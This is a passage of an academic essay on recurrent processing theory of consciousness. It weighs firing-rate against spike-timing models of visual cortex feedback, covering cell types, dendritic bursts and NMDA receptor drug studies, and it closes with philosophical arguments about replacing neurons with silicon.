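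Histed and Maunsell tested whether synchrony makes spikes more effective, in an experiment that Roelfsema describes. They used light to activate V1 neurons in mice, and the mice had to report when they detected the activation. A strong 3-millisecond pulse made the neurons fire in a synchronous burst, while a weaker 100-millisecond pulse raised their firing slightly for longer. When the total light energy was the same, both pulses produced the same number of extra spikes, and the mice detected them equally well. Pulsing the light at gamma frequencies made no difference either.

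This is strong evidence that whatever the mice used to detect V1 activity can add up spikes over 100 milliseconds. It is weaker evidence about recurrent processing, because the light acted on many neurons regardless of what they normally respond to, and detecting a pulse does not require the mouse to separate a figure from its background. The experiment also tested how the rest of the brain responds to V1, not how V1 responds to feedback. The effect of a spike from a higher area might depend on when it reaches a V1 neuron, even if later areas respond only to the number of spikes V1 sends.

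### Roelfsema's case for firing rates

Roelfsema's positive argument begins with the timing of attention. In visual, parietal and frontal areas, the first response to an object is typically similar whether or not an animal attends to it, and the firing rate rises for attended objects only in the later, recurrent phase. In one set of V1 recordings made during curve tracing, the increase appeared after 113 milliseconds near the start of the curve and after 240 milliseconds near the end. V1, V4 and the frontal eye fields, which help control eye movements, show the increase at almost the same time. Neurons in different areas that respond to the same object are therefore more active over the same period, though their individual spikes need not coincide.

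The limit of one object at a time also fits human behaviour. When Houtkamp and Roelfsema gave people several curves to trace, the participants traced them one after another. Synchrony could in principle mark all the curves at once, so a defender of synchrony would need to explain why people trace them one by one.

Roelfsema also argues that gamma rhythms are poorly suited to communication between areas. Spikes in the input layer of V2 lag those in V1 by about 3 milliseconds. After four steps with the same delay, the lag would be 12 milliseconds, more than half of a 20-millisecond cycle, and signals that took different routes would arrive out of step. A defender of communication through coherence could reply that areas might adjust their rhythms to allow for the delay. But Siegel and colleagues recorded from monkeys holding two items in memory and could decode the items about 7 per cent more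 accurately at the best phase of the gamma cycle than at the worst, which suggests that the phase matters only slightly.

Xin, Yan and Li (2025), in *A central and unified role of corticocortical feedback in parsing visual scenes*, found that feedback from V4 mainly modifies the late part of V1 responses in monkeys. This feedback also changed how much the responses of V1 neurons vary together, but that change did not alter the neural population code. So at least some of feedback's effects on correlations seem to make little difference to the information the population carries.

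Even if firing rates carry the feedback signal, not every rate model can represent it, because firing rates also depend on contrast. A bright background can make a V1 neuron fire faster than a dim figure does. Roelfsema's answer is that the brain can compare neurons, because attention affects some much more than others. Suppose that a dim figure makes the unaffected neurons fire 20 times a second and the affected ones 30, while a brighter background makes both groups fire 25 times a second. The average is 25 in both cases, but only the figure produces a difference between the groups. A population model that averages the two groups would lose this difference, but a neuron-level model, or a population model with a variable for each group, would keep it.

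Roelfsema's account also conflicts in part with Lamme's. Roelfsema identifies the increase in firing with attention to an object and suggests that it partly corresponds to the broadcasting described by workspace theory, whereas Lamme thinks people can consciously see objects they are not attending to. There is some evidence that the increase does not require attention. *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds* reports stronger V1 and V4 responses to convex and closed figures even though the task directed attention away from the textures, but notes that the figures may have attracted attention anyway. Lamme and Roelfsema can disagree about what the signal does for consciousness and still accept that firing rates carry it.

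Roelfsema told Medical Xpress (2023) that many scientists still believed in the synchronisation theory, which he called incorrect. A later exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* was about whether the brain has a binding problem to solve. *Beyond binding from modular to natural vision* (2025), by Scholte and de Haan, traces the problem to an older view of the visual cortex as a set of separate modules for features such as colour and motion. Roelfsema and Serre responded in *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025), and Scholte and de Haan replied in *Beyond binding* (2026) that areas can specialise without separating features completely. If Scholte and de Haan are right, the brain has less need for a special signal to join features, whether that signal is carried by firing rates or spike timing. The brain would still have to separate figures from backgrounds, so recurrent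 processing would keep the function that Lamme now emphasises.

### Different cells respond in different ways

If firing rates carry the feedback signal, a modeller still has to decide which cells' rates to include, and the single inhibitory population in the original Wilson-Cowan equations may not be enough. In *The essential role of recurrent processing for figure-ground perception in mice*, Kirchberger, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) showed mice textured figures while recording from excitatory pyramidal cells and from parvalbumin (PV), vasoactive intestinal peptide (VIP) and somatostatin (SST, which Mollard and colleagues call SOM) inhibitory cells.

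| Cell type in mouse V1 | Response to a figure compared with the background |
|---|---|
| Pyramidal | Stronger |
| PV | Stronger, with the largest difference |
| VIP | Stronger |
| SST | Weaker |

A model with a single inhibitory variable can miss this pattern. Suppose a patch has equal numbers of PV and SST cells, all firing 20 times a second for the background. For a figure, the PV cells rise to 24 and the SST cells fall to 16. The average inhibitory rate is still 20, so the variable's value would not change. But PV cells mostly inhibit the cell bodies of pyramidal cells, while SST cells mostly inhibit their dendrites, including the distant branches where much of the feedback arrives. Less SST activity could therefore let more feedback through even when total inhibition stays the same.

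The difference helps to cause figure-ground modulation. When Kirchberger and colleagues silenced VIP cells, which inhibit SST cells, the modulation in V1 decreased. A later study from the same laboratory, *Contextual drive of neuronal responses in mouse V1*, used grey disks on various backgrounds. The late responses to the disks were strongest in the layers of V1 that receive feedback, and the effect was particularly strong in VIP cells. Responses were also strongest when the disk looked like an object in front of the background rather than a hole in it, which links them to perceptual organisation.

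Models fitted to recordings also need several inhibitory variables. *Characteristics and dynamical signatures of recurrent cortical circuits during context-dependent processing* (2026) finds that the circuit needs both PV and SST cells to stay stable, though how much it needs SST cells probably depends on the stimulus. The type with the greatest effect on the excitatory cells changes with the stimulus and with position in the visual field, so no fixed mixture of the two types could replace both.

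Neurons of the same type can also differ in the feedback they send. *Border-ownership tuning determines the connectivity between V4 and V1* (2024) tested how V4 cells that prefer a figure on one side of an edge affect V1. The results fit a scheme in which these cells send positive feedback towards the side they prefer and negative feedback towards the other. A model that uses a single number for all feedback from V4 to V1 cannot represent both positive and negative feedback.

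Modellers can fix all of this without simulating spikes. Mollard and colleagues gave VIP and SOM cells separate units, and Hu and colleagues gave each edge a pair of units, one for each side. So the cell-type evidence counts against the two-variable version of the Wilson-Cowan equations, not against rate models in general. It is uncertain how many cell types the human visual cortex requires, because most of the evidence comes from mice. *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* reports that humans, macaques and mouse lemurs easily separated figures from backgrounds by their opposite motion, while mice had great difficulty and memorised the textures instead. *Characterizing figure-ground response modulation in human visual cortex* describes some small regions of human V1 to V3 that respond more to figures and others that respond more to backgrounds, but each region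 contains many types of cell.

### Bursts and dendrites

A pyramidal cell has two main groups of dendrites. Those near the cell body receive much of the feedforward input, and those at the far end of a long branch, near the surface of the cortex, receive much of the feedback. This feedback often has little effect by itself. But if it arrives at about the same time as the cell fires, it can trigger a prolonged, largely calcium-driven electrical response in the dendrite, and the cell then fires a burst of two or more spikes in quick succession.

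Naud and Sprekeler (2018), in *Sparse bursts optimize information transmission in a multiplexed neural code*, used theory and simulations to show how a population of such cells could send two signals at once. They count a single spike or a whole burst as one event. The rate of events mainly reflects the input near the cell body, and the proportion of events that are bursts mainly reflects the input to the far dendrites. Other neurons can separate the two signals because some synapses weaken during a burst and so respond mostly to its first spike, while others strengthen and respond mostly to bursts.

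An ordinary firing rate mixes these signals. Suppose every burst has three spikes. A cell with 10 events a second, one of them a burst, fires 12 spikes a second, and so does a cell with 8 events a second, two of them bursts. The second cell has less feedforward input and more feedback, but a model with only the total rate can't distinguish the two cells. The figure-ground recordings don't show which signal increased, since a stronger late response could come from more events, more bursts or both.

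Adding a second variable would largely fix the model. Each population would have an event rate and a burst rate, with separate connection strengths for the two signals, and feedback would control the proportion of bursts. The model would still not need individual spike times, because Naud and Sprekeler's code already consists of population averages. The exact equations of Montbrió and colleagues are a precedent, since they also add a second smooth variable, the average voltage.

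A burst variable works less well for single neurons. A cell with 10 events a second averages only one event in 100 milliseconds, and that event either is a burst or isn't. The brain therefore needs many cells with similar feedback to convey a burst proportion such as 20 per cent that quickly. If the cells have distinctive feedback connections, a smooth burst variable for each one describes the cell's probability of bursting and not what it does. As with ordinary spikes, the model would capture the effects on other neurons accurately only if those neurons averaged over enough inputs.

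No one knows whether the visual cortex uses this code. Evidence that the dendrites matter for perception comes from touch. In *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, Takahashi and colleagues (2016) trained mice to report small movements of a whisker and measured calcium activity in the far dendrites of pyramidal cells in the area for touch. The activity was related to the weakest movement a mouse could detect, and manipulating the dendrites shifted this threshold. The experiment shows that active dendrites influence detection, but not that other neurons respond to bursts separately from the overall rate. Histed and Maunsell's light pulses are not evidence against a burst code either, because they varied how closely spikes coincided across the population, not whether feedback made particular cells burst.

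## What silencing and drug experiments show about synapses and plasticity

Recordings can show that late V1 activity, dendrites or receptors correlate with perception, but only an intervention can show whether perception depends on them. Experimenters have silenced the late activity with light and used drugs to block the receptors thought to support it. A modeller can also remove the late activity from a firing-rate model, but the model has no receptors to block. So it matters for these models whether the drugs affect vision by changing the chemistry of synapses or only by changing how neurons fire.

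### Silencing the late response

Kirchberger and colleagues also used light to switch off V1 at different moments while mice either detected a grating (a striped patch) on a plain grey background or found a textured figure on a textured background. When they blocked the whole V1 response, the mice did badly at both tasks, as if they were largely blind. When they waited until just after the feedforward response, Roelfsema reports, the mice could still detect gratings but could no longer separate figures from backgrounds. Late V1 activity is therefore necessary for the figure-ground task. Silencing higher visual areas also reduced figure-ground modulation in V1, so feedback contributes to this late activity.

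Late silencing might also impair performance more in any task that takes longer. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* reports that silencing mouse V1 from 200 milliseconds after a stimulus changed impaired performance only in sessions where the mice responded slowly. If figures take longer to find than gratings, some of the mice's difficulty in Kirchberger's experiment may have come from losing V1 activity before they had decided.

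A more selective method is to switch off feedback to V1 while leaving its local connections and feedforward input working. In *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, researchers inactivated the ends of the axons that run from V4 to V1 while monkeys did an attention task. Single V1 cells responded less strongly, and the population encoded the stimuli less accurately, mainly in the upper layers. In a rate model, the equivalent is to lower the strength of one feedback connection.

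Neither kind of silencing stops activity without also changing the chemistry at the synapse. When a feedback axon stops firing, it also stops releasing its transmitter, so the receptors it would have opened stay closed and any plasticity they would have triggered doesn't happen. All of these results are therefore consistent with the view that the receptors matter in themselves.

### Blocking receptors in monkeys

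Glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the cortex, acts on several types of receptor. *NMDA Receptor Antagonist Ketamine Impairs Feature Integration in Visual Perception* (Meuwese, van Loon and colleagues, 2013) compares two of them, AMPA and NMDA receptors. AMPA receptors work quickly and probably carry most of the feedforward signal. A magnesium ion blocks the channel of an NMDA receptor until other input, usually through AMPA receptors, has raised the cell's voltage. The channel then opens slowly, and its current fades slowly. An NMDA receptor can therefore amplify the response of a cell that is already active, which is roughly what feedback does in the figure-ground networks. NMDA receptors also seem to be relatively more common in the upper layers of the visual cortex, at synapses that receive recurrent signals.

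Self, Kooijmans and colleagues, including Lamme and Roelfsema, tested this division of labour in *Different glutamate receptors convey feedforward and recurrent processing in macaque V1* (2012) by applying tiny amounts of drugs to macaque V1. CNQX, which blocks AMPA receptors, weakened the visual response but did not reduce figure-ground modulation. APV and ifenprodil, which block NMDA receptors, reduced the modulation. One of these two drugs lowered overall V1 activity and the other raised it, so the loss of modulation was not simply a result of weaker firing.

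This is the best evidence that NMDA receptors contribute to the signal central to recurrent processing theory, but it doesn't show that the monkeys needed these receptors to see the figure. The drugs affected only a small part of V1 and the figures were easy to see, so Self and colleagues neither expected nor found an effect on behaviour, as Meuwese and colleagues note.

Other effects of feedback don't depend on NMDA receptors in the same way. *Attention-Induced Variance and Noise Correlation Reduction in Macaque V1* reports that, in two monkeys, attention normally raised the firing rates of V1 neurons and made their responses less variable and less correlated. Blocking NMDA receptors disrupted the effects on variability and correlation, but attention still raised the firing rates. The researchers had expected the rate increase to disappear as well, because both attention and figure-ground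 modulation are thought to rely on feedback to V1. The result fits poorly with Roelfsema's view that figure-ground modulation and object-based attention are the same enhancement. It also means that a modeller can't represent blocking the receptor just by weakening all feedback.

### Ketamine and memantine in people

Meuwese and colleagues, including Lamme, then tested whether ketamine, an NMDA blocker, affects perception in people. They gave 20 volunteers a low dose in one session and a placebo in another, two weeks apart, and analysed the data from 16. On each trial, participants identified a letter at the centre of the screen and judged whether three slanted lines among many horizontal ones formed a row or a column. A mask followed 66 to 467 milliseconds after the display appeared.

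Ketamine made the participants worse at both judging the lines (p = 0.002) and identifying the letter (p = 0.004), but it impaired the line judgments significantly more (p = 0.01). The drug accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation not due to other factors in the line task and about 48 per cent in the letter task. The impairment did not change detectably with the delay before the mask, so it was present even when the task was easy.

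This was not a clean test of recurrent processing. All the participants could tell when they had received ketamine. Two-thirds reported blurred vision, dizziness or confusion, and Meuwese and colleagues acknowledge that blurring could explain the result. They also did not record brain activity, so they could not show that ketamine had spared the feedforward sweep.

Noorman and colleagues (2024), in *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, used memantine, an NMDA blocker with relatively mild side effects, and recorded brain activity from the scalp. Their stimulus included a Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with missing wedges make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. They trained a computer program to detect three features of the stimulus from the recordings: local contrast (a marker of feedforward processing), aligned lines (a marker of horizontal connections)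 and the illusory triangle (a marker of feedback). In the first experiment, masking lowered the program's score by 0.123 for the illusion but only 0.012 for contrast, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This fits the assumption that masking interrupts recurrent processing and largely spares the feedforward sweep.

Both experiments were double-blind crossovers in which each participant took 20 milligrams of memantine on one day and a placebo on another. All the participants were men. Noorman and colleagues predicted that memantine would make the illusion harder to detect in the recordings, but the drug made it easier to detect.

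| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 29 | 27 |
| Detection of the illusion from brain activity | Better (p < 0.001) | Better when unmasked and relevant to the task (p = 0.002) |
| Average improvement, in standard deviations of the participants' individual changes | About 0.8 | About 0.6 |
| Detection of contrast from brain activity | No clear change | No clear change |
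| Detection of aligned lines from brain activity | No clear change | Slightly better |
| Participants' own ability to see the illusion | No change | No change |

The figures for the first experiment come from the first of two targets in a rapid stream of images. For the second target, memantine helped only when the target was unmasked and came long enough after the first for people to attend to it. The statistical tests for this pattern were mostly inconclusive, so it is weak evidence that the drug acts only on consciously seen stimuli. In the masked condition of the first experiment, the program couldn't detect the illusion at all, so a drug could hardly have made detection worse.

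*The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), the doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, which relies on NMDA receptors. The memantine data support a weaker conclusion, that partly blocking NMDA receptors can change a late signal associated with feedback. But memantine made that signal clearer, and people saw the triangle equally well with or without the drug.

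### Why the drugs cannot separate chemistry from activity

Receptors carry the current that makes a neuron more or less likely to fire, so a drug that blocks them changes the neuron's activity as well as its chemistry. *On the Physiological Modulation and Potential Mechanisms Underlying Parieto-Occipital Alpha Oscillations* reports that in monkey V1, AMPA blockers and NMDA blockers both weakened the alpha rhythm (roughly 10 cycles per second), but only NMDA blockers strengthened gamma activity. If a person sees less well after taking an NMDA blocker, the cause could be less repetition of the right operations (the algorithmic reading of the theory), fewer returning signals between physical neurons (the implementational reading), or the loss of a biological process that consciousness needs (the biological reading). All three readings predict that the person will see less well.

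Besides NMDA receptors, ketamine affects dopamine and serotonin receptors, and memantine affects some acetylcholine receptors. The two drugs also act on different groups of NMDA receptors. Noorman and colleagues speculate that memantine acts on NMDA receptors outside synapses in inhibitory cells. This would raise acetylcholine levels, which could make visual responses stronger and less variable. If so, the drug improved the illusion signal by changing activity across a network, and the result is weak evidence about whether feedback synapses need NMDA receptors.

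Drugs that act mainly on other receptors can disrupt the same kind of processing. Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998), in *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, found that the anaesthetic isoflurane suppressed figure-ground modulation in monkeys but did not change which features V1 neurons preferred. Isoflurane acts on NMDA receptors but also on receptors for the inhibitory transmitters GABA and glycine. Meuwese and colleagues cite two drugs that act on GABA receptors. Pentobarbital abolished V1 responses to contours, and lorazepam made people worse at detecting figures while leaving their early brain responses relatively intact.

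This makes it more likely that the drugs impair perception through a shared effect on recurrent activity than through separate chemical effects on consciousness. NMDA receptors could still have a special role, because weaker recurrent activity would also activate fewer of them.

An experiment on mice comes closer to separating the two. *Top-Down Suppression of Sensory Cortex in an NMDAR Hypofunction Model of Psychosis* reports that blocking NMDA receptors throughout the brain reduced the response of V1 neurons to their preferred stimulus by 60 per cent. The response also fell by 31 per cent in control mice, probably because they had seen the stimulus repeatedly. When the researchers then inactivated the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal area that sends signals to V1, the reduction shrank to 37 per cent, even though the receptors were still blocked. Much of the drug's effect on V1 therefore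 came from altered signals elsewhere. But the researchers measured the size of the visual response, not figure-ground modulation, and the result doesn't show whether the mice saw any better.

### An NMDA receptor as a term in an equation

A modeller can put the receptor's two main electrical properties into a rate model. In the earlier example of two visual areas, r₁ was the rate in the lower area, r₂ the rate in the higher one, and I the visual input. One more variable, s, can represent how active the NMDA receptors at the feedback synapses are:

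τ dr₁/dt = −r₁ + I + b·s·r₁/(r₁ + 10)

τ dr₂/dt = −r₂ + a·r₁

τₛ ds/dt = −s + r₂

The last equation models the receptor's slow decay. Noorman and colleagues give a decay time of about 100 milliseconds for NMDA receptors, so τₛ can be 100 while τ stays at 10. The fraction r₁/(r₁ + 10) stands for the magnesium block, which lets feedback amplify a response but not start one. The fraction is 0 when the lower area is silent, one half when the area fires 10 spikes per second, and close to 1 when it fires very fast.

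If I is 10 and a and b are both 0.8, the lower area settles at 16.7 spikes per second, as in the earlier example. But the increase due to feedback takes well over 100 milliseconds to reach half its final size, compared with about 36 before.

The model can also imitate Self and colleagues' drug experiments. Suppose a drug reaches only a small patch of the lower area, so the higher area keeps sending the same feedback. In the model, blocking AMPA receptors halves the visual input to the patch, and blocking NMDA receptors sets b to zero there.

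| Drug in the patch | Rate without feedback (spikes/s) | Rate with feedback (spikes/s) | Increase due to feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| AMPA blocker | 5 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| NMDA blocker | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the model, the AMPA blocker halves the visual response but removes less than a fifth of the increase, while the NMDA blocker removes the whole increase and does not change the visual response. Self and colleagues found a less clear-cut version of this pattern. Because the model produces the pattern without receptors or spikes, their result is compatible with the view that NMDA receptors matter only because they make feedback slow and dependent on activity.

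These equations are still a crude description of a synapse. Real excitatory synapses usually contain both types of receptor. The magnesium block depends on the voltage at the synapse, which can differ from the voltage at the cell body if the synapse is on a distant branch of a dendrite, so the cell's firing rate is only a rough substitute. A single variable also can't distinguish the groups of NMDA receptors that ketamine and memantine act on. A modeller could describe the currents better by adding a variable for each dendrite and each group of receptors. The equations would still leave out the calcium that enters through the channel and the molecular events that follow, unless the modeller added variables for those too.

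### Learning from rates and learning from spikes

The simplest Hebbian rule for a rate model is dw/dt = η·r₁·r₂, where w is the strength of the connection between two areas, r₁ and r₂ are their firing rates, and η is the learning rate. In the example, the two areas settle at 10 and 8 spikes per second without feedback, and at 16.7 and 13.3 with it. The product of the rates rises from 80 to 222, so the connection strengthens almost three times as fast with feedback.

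Lamme's argument needs a sharper contrast between recurrent processing and the feedforward sweep, and a threshold would provide it. If the product had to exceed 100 to change the connection, only the recurrent response would change it. A rate model can include such a threshold, but the modeller has to choose its value.

Many real synapses follow a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. In its usual form, a synapse strengthens if the incoming spike arrives a few milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and weakens if it arrives a few milliseconds after. Suppose two neurons each fire 10 times a second. The synapse strengthens if the sender always fires 5 milliseconds before the receiver and weakens if it always fires 5 milliseconds after, but a rule that uses only the two firing rates makes the same change in both cases.

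If two connected neurons fire independently, each fires first equally often and the average change in the synapse depends only on their rates, so little accuracy is lost by using a rate rule. The order is less random in a feedback loop, where a V1 spike can help to trigger a spike in a higher area and the signal may return to V1 about 10 or 20 milliseconds after the first spike. For an isolated pair of spikes, the timing rule would weaken the returning synapse, while a Hebbian rate rule would strengthen it. With sustained firing, returning signals also arrive before later V1 spikes, so the overall effect depends on the full pattern of activity. In a rate model with learning, recurrence can therefore change connections, as it does in the cortex, but some of those changes may go in the wrong direction.

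### Whether Lamme's argument needs learning

Mollard and colleagues trained a network to trace curves. Its recurrent activity guided changes in its own connections, so during training it did roughly what Lamme thinks recurrent processing does in the brain. If the modellers then set the learning rate to zero, the network would trace the next curve with exactly the same activity but learn nothing from it. Whether this frozen network still satisfies the argument depends on whether the recurrent activity is enough or the connections must also change.

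| Possible requirement | Frozen rate model | Rate model that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity of the kind that would drive learning | Met | Met |
| Connections that can change in response to this activity | Not met | Met |
| A change in connections every time a stimulus is seen | Not met | Met only if every stimulus changes them |
| Change through NMDA receptors and the molecules they activate | Not met | Not met |

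The first requirement is closest to what Lamme argues, since the Hebbian condition concerns only joint activity. He also claims that we need consciousness to learn, but it doesn't follow that consciousness requires learning, so a person who stopped forming new connections might still see.

If seeing always required a synaptic change, a very familiar room could disappear from view because the viewer had little left to learn from it, but this doesn't happen. Lamme could reply that practice makes some processing unconscious, as he suggested in 2015. But that happens when the brain builds a fast feedforward route for a particular task, and he gives no reason to think that people stop seeing whatever no longer changes their synapses.

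Requiring the capacity to change is more defensible, because recurrence and plasticity do occur together in a normal brain. But suppose two copies of a network receive the same picture, and only one has learning switched on. Their activity over the next 300 milliseconds is almost identical, since connections change slowly. Under this requirement, only the network that can learn could be a candidate for conscious vision. Lamme's argument doesn't explain why a difference that has hardly affected anything yet should matter to what the network experiences now.

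The human evidence can't show which of these versions is right. Noorman and colleagues divided each experiment into four periods and found no sign that memantine affected how participants' detection of the illusion changed across them. Participants also saw the illusion as well on memantine as on placebo. But the drug may not have impaired plasticity in the visual cortex enough to test whether seeing depends on it.

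If joint activity is enough, a rate model with frozen weights can satisfy the argument, and the appeal to plasticity no longer supports the biological reading. If the argument requires real NMDA receptors, even a rate model that learns perfectly fails, but the reason must then be something about the receptors other than their role in learning, which the model already reproduces.

### An experiment that would separate them

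Experimenters could test the plasticity argument by stopping synapses from strengthening without blocking the current through NMDA receptors. Calcium that enters through these receptors activates an enzyme called CaMKII, which helps to strengthen the synapse. CaMKII could be inhibited in the visual cortex of mice while they learn to find textured figures. If figure-ground modulation stayed normal and the mice could still find the figures but stopped improving with practice, figure-ground perception would need the recurrent activity and not the learning that usually follows it.

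The opposite experiment would keep the NMDA receptors blocked and restore the activity. A computer would have to monitor the higher areas continuously, calculate how much their feedback would normally have raised each V1 cell's firing rate, and use light to supply the difference. It would in effect run the NMDA equation above in place of the living synapses. Playing back a recording would not be enough because, as in the two-area example, it would not restore the loop. No one can yet do this for enough cells at once, and the drug would have to act widely enough to impair perception before the activity was restored.

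The experimenters could compare a version in which the light restores only the firing rates, leaving the timing of individual spikes random, with one in which it also reproduces the normal spike times. If the mice found the figures in both versions, rates would be enough for this task. If they found them only with the normal spike times, a standard rate model would be missing something that figure-ground perception uses, regardless of the chemistry of the synapses.

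If the mice succeeded with the receptors still blocked, this would show that the receptors contribute to figure-ground perception through their effect on neural activity, but not that the mice consciously saw the figures. If V1 sends the same spikes as before, the rest of the brain will respond as before, and the mouse will behave the same way. A defender of the biological reading could therefore say that the mouse was now finding figures without seeing them. Lamme could not easily agree if he kept to his 2006 proposal, which counts sufficiently strong recurrent interactions as evidence of experience. He would have to decide whether a loop that passes through a computer counts as recurrent processing.

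## Arguments about level of description and hardware

If a computer used light to restore a mouse's missing feedback, the mouse could behave normally, but its behaviour would not settle whether it consciously saw anything. Philosophers have long argued about cases like this, where something else takes over the work of neurons and behaviour stays the same. Their arguments bear on how much of the brain's detail a firing-rate model must keep and whether the kind of machine running it matters.

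### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. A functional organisation consists of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the earlier states of the others and on outside input. It does not matter what the components are made of. The two systems must also be in matching states, since a sleeping twin may share someone's organisation but not their experiences.

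To defend the principle, Chalmers supposes that it is false and that a silicon copy of a person's brain experiences nothing. A surgeon could turn the person into this copy gradually. The first chip replaces one neuron, and it receives and sends the same electrical and chemical signals as that neuron did. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. By the end no neurons remain, and the person has behaved normally throughout.

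If the final copy experiences nothing, experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. Chalmers thinks sudden vanishing is very unlikely, because swapping one neuron back and forth would then switch a whole field of experience on and off. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through the process might watch a basketball game, describe the players' bright red uniforms, and experience only a tepid pink. This person would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about almost everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds it more plausible that experience doesn't fade.

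In a second version of the argument, the surgeon installs a silicon circuit alongside a neural one that makes up at most a tenth of the brain, with a switch to transfer control between them. If the two circuits produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change how an apple looks to the person from red to blue and back, and the person would notice nothing even while looking straight at it. Chalmers considers this even harder to believe. He offers both versions as reasons to find his principle plausible, not as proofs.

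John Searle imagined a patient who does notice. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form this new belief without some change in how the brain works, and the surgeon has preserved how it works at every step.

The principle applies to organisation at a "fine enough grain", by which Chalmers means enough detail to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser level might be too. The argument therefore doesn't require a chip to copy everything inside a neuron.

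Now suppose that each chip is a unit of a neuron-level rate model. A chip that connects to living tissue needs one converter to estimate a rate from incoming spikes and another to send out spikes at random times, at the unit's current rate. Inside the replaced region, the units can pass rates to each other directly.

The replacement could change how the remaining neurons respond. If two neurons always fire together, 40 times a second, a third cell that receives input from both gets 40 coincidences a second. If rate units replace the two neurons, their converters send spikes at unrelated times, and the spikes fall within 2 milliseconds of each other only about 6 times a second. A cell that adds up its input over 100 milliseconds would hardly be affected, but one that responds only to coincidences would almost stop firing.

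The randomness is not a problem in itself, because real neurons are noisy too. The person has to remain disposed to behave in the same ways, but doesn't have to do exactly what they would have done without the operation. Schmutz and colleagues found conditions under which the randomness of separate spikes averages out in a large network, even if no two neurons have the same connections. Where those conditions hold, the gradual replacement argument supports neuron-level rate units almost as well as it supports perfect artificial neurons. If vision depends on precise spike timing, the person's behaviour will change and the argument won't apply. Chalmers likewise says that a silicon part that fails to do a neuron's job is no counterexample to his principle, and that the principle then gives no reason to think the resulting system is conscious.

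The argument is much weaker for population rate models. Suppose the surgeon replaces 1,000 cells with one variable. The cells sent different signals to different targets, but the variable can send only one value. If half the cells responded most to lines slanting left and half to lines slanting right, their average would be the same for both slants, and the person might no longer be able to tell the two apart. A separate variable for each half would fix this, but every further distinction that affects behaviour would need another variable. Averaging is harmless only if the cells in each group are interchangeable.

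Even if the new variable sent the right signals to the rest of the brain, the loops among the 1,000 cells would be gone. Losing them changes the organisation at the level of neurons, so only Chalmers's remark that a coarser level "might also work" could apply here. He doesn't argue for that remark, and some levels are clearly too coarse, such as his own example of describing the brain as two components, one for each hemisphere.

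Supporters of recurrent processing theory also have a reason to be wary of the argument. A feedforward network made by unrolling the visual cortex could, for a limited time, send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so the person would still insist that the uniforms were bright red. The theory classes feedforward processing as unconscious, which implies that the person would be wrong. Chalmers's principle doesn't cover this network, because its organisation is different, but it seems just as odd that a clear-headed person could be so wrong about their experience. Anyone who uses this intuition to defend rate units has to explain why it doesn't also apply to the feedforward network.

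Lamme could reject the intuition. He thinks brain recordings can count as evidence of experience in a patient who denies seeing anything, so he accepts that people can be wrong about what they experience. But rejecting it would remove much of the support that gradual replacement gives to rate models.

The version with the switch has a related gap. Chalmers concedes that experience at the unattended edge of vision might change without the person noticing. He thinks this would be strange, since experience would then depend on organisation alone where the person was paying attention but not elsewhere. The gap matters more for recurrent processing theory than for most theories, because the theory's distinctive claim is about stimuli that people experience without attending to or reporting them.

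### What living cells might add

Rosa Cao, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), questions how easily anything else could do a neuron's job. She argues that what a part has to do limits what it can be made of, and that neuroscientists keep finding more things that neurons do. For example, neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and can affect nearby cells without a synapse. The more of these things a replacement has to do, the more it would have to resemble a neuron.

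Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a related argument in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016). The processes that keep a cell alive happen among molecules in water, at a scale where heat constantly jostles everything. A computer might share a brain's organisation in outline and still work quite differently in detail. If experience depends on those details, sharing the outline isn't enough to produce it.

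Chalmers's argument allows for some of this. If the brain's supporting cells, the glia, contribute to how it works, they count as components and the surgeon has to replace them too. If no artificial part could do what a neuron does, a silicon brain with the same organisation is impossible, but the principle is still true. Mogensen likewise notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the organisation consciousness requires.

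This protects the principle but doesn't help rate models, which deliberately leave out gases, glia and most of a neuron's chemistry. A functionalist would reply that an omission matters only if it changes how the system works at the relevant level. If nitric oxide changes how active neighbouring cells are, a modeller can add a slow variable for its concentration. Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's arguments are therefore a reason to add more variables, but not spike times in particular.

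Adding variables to a firing-rate model would not satisfy someone who thinks consciousness depends on being alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that the right computations may not be sufficient for consciousness, and that being alive may be necessary. On his account, perception is closely tied to how the brain regulates the body. He also argues that a brain's activity is hard to separate from its physical makeup, whereas software can move from one computer to another.

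The philosopher Ned Block, in *Can only meat machines be conscious?* (2025), distinguishes the computational role of a process from the biological mechanism that carries it out. He argues that consciousness might require particular mechanisms as well as the roles they perform. Emphasising roles strengthens the case that advanced AI is conscious, while emphasising mechanisms strengthens the case for simple animals. Recurrent processing theory can be read as a claim about roles or about mechanisms. Amplifying a response that has already begun is a role, which a rate equation can perform, and the NMDA receptor is one mechanism that performs it.

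Chalmers argues against such views by pointing out that the molecules in a brain change constantly while the brain keeps working the same way. If experience depended on such details, it might be changing all the time without anyone noticing. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience if these ordinary changes don't.

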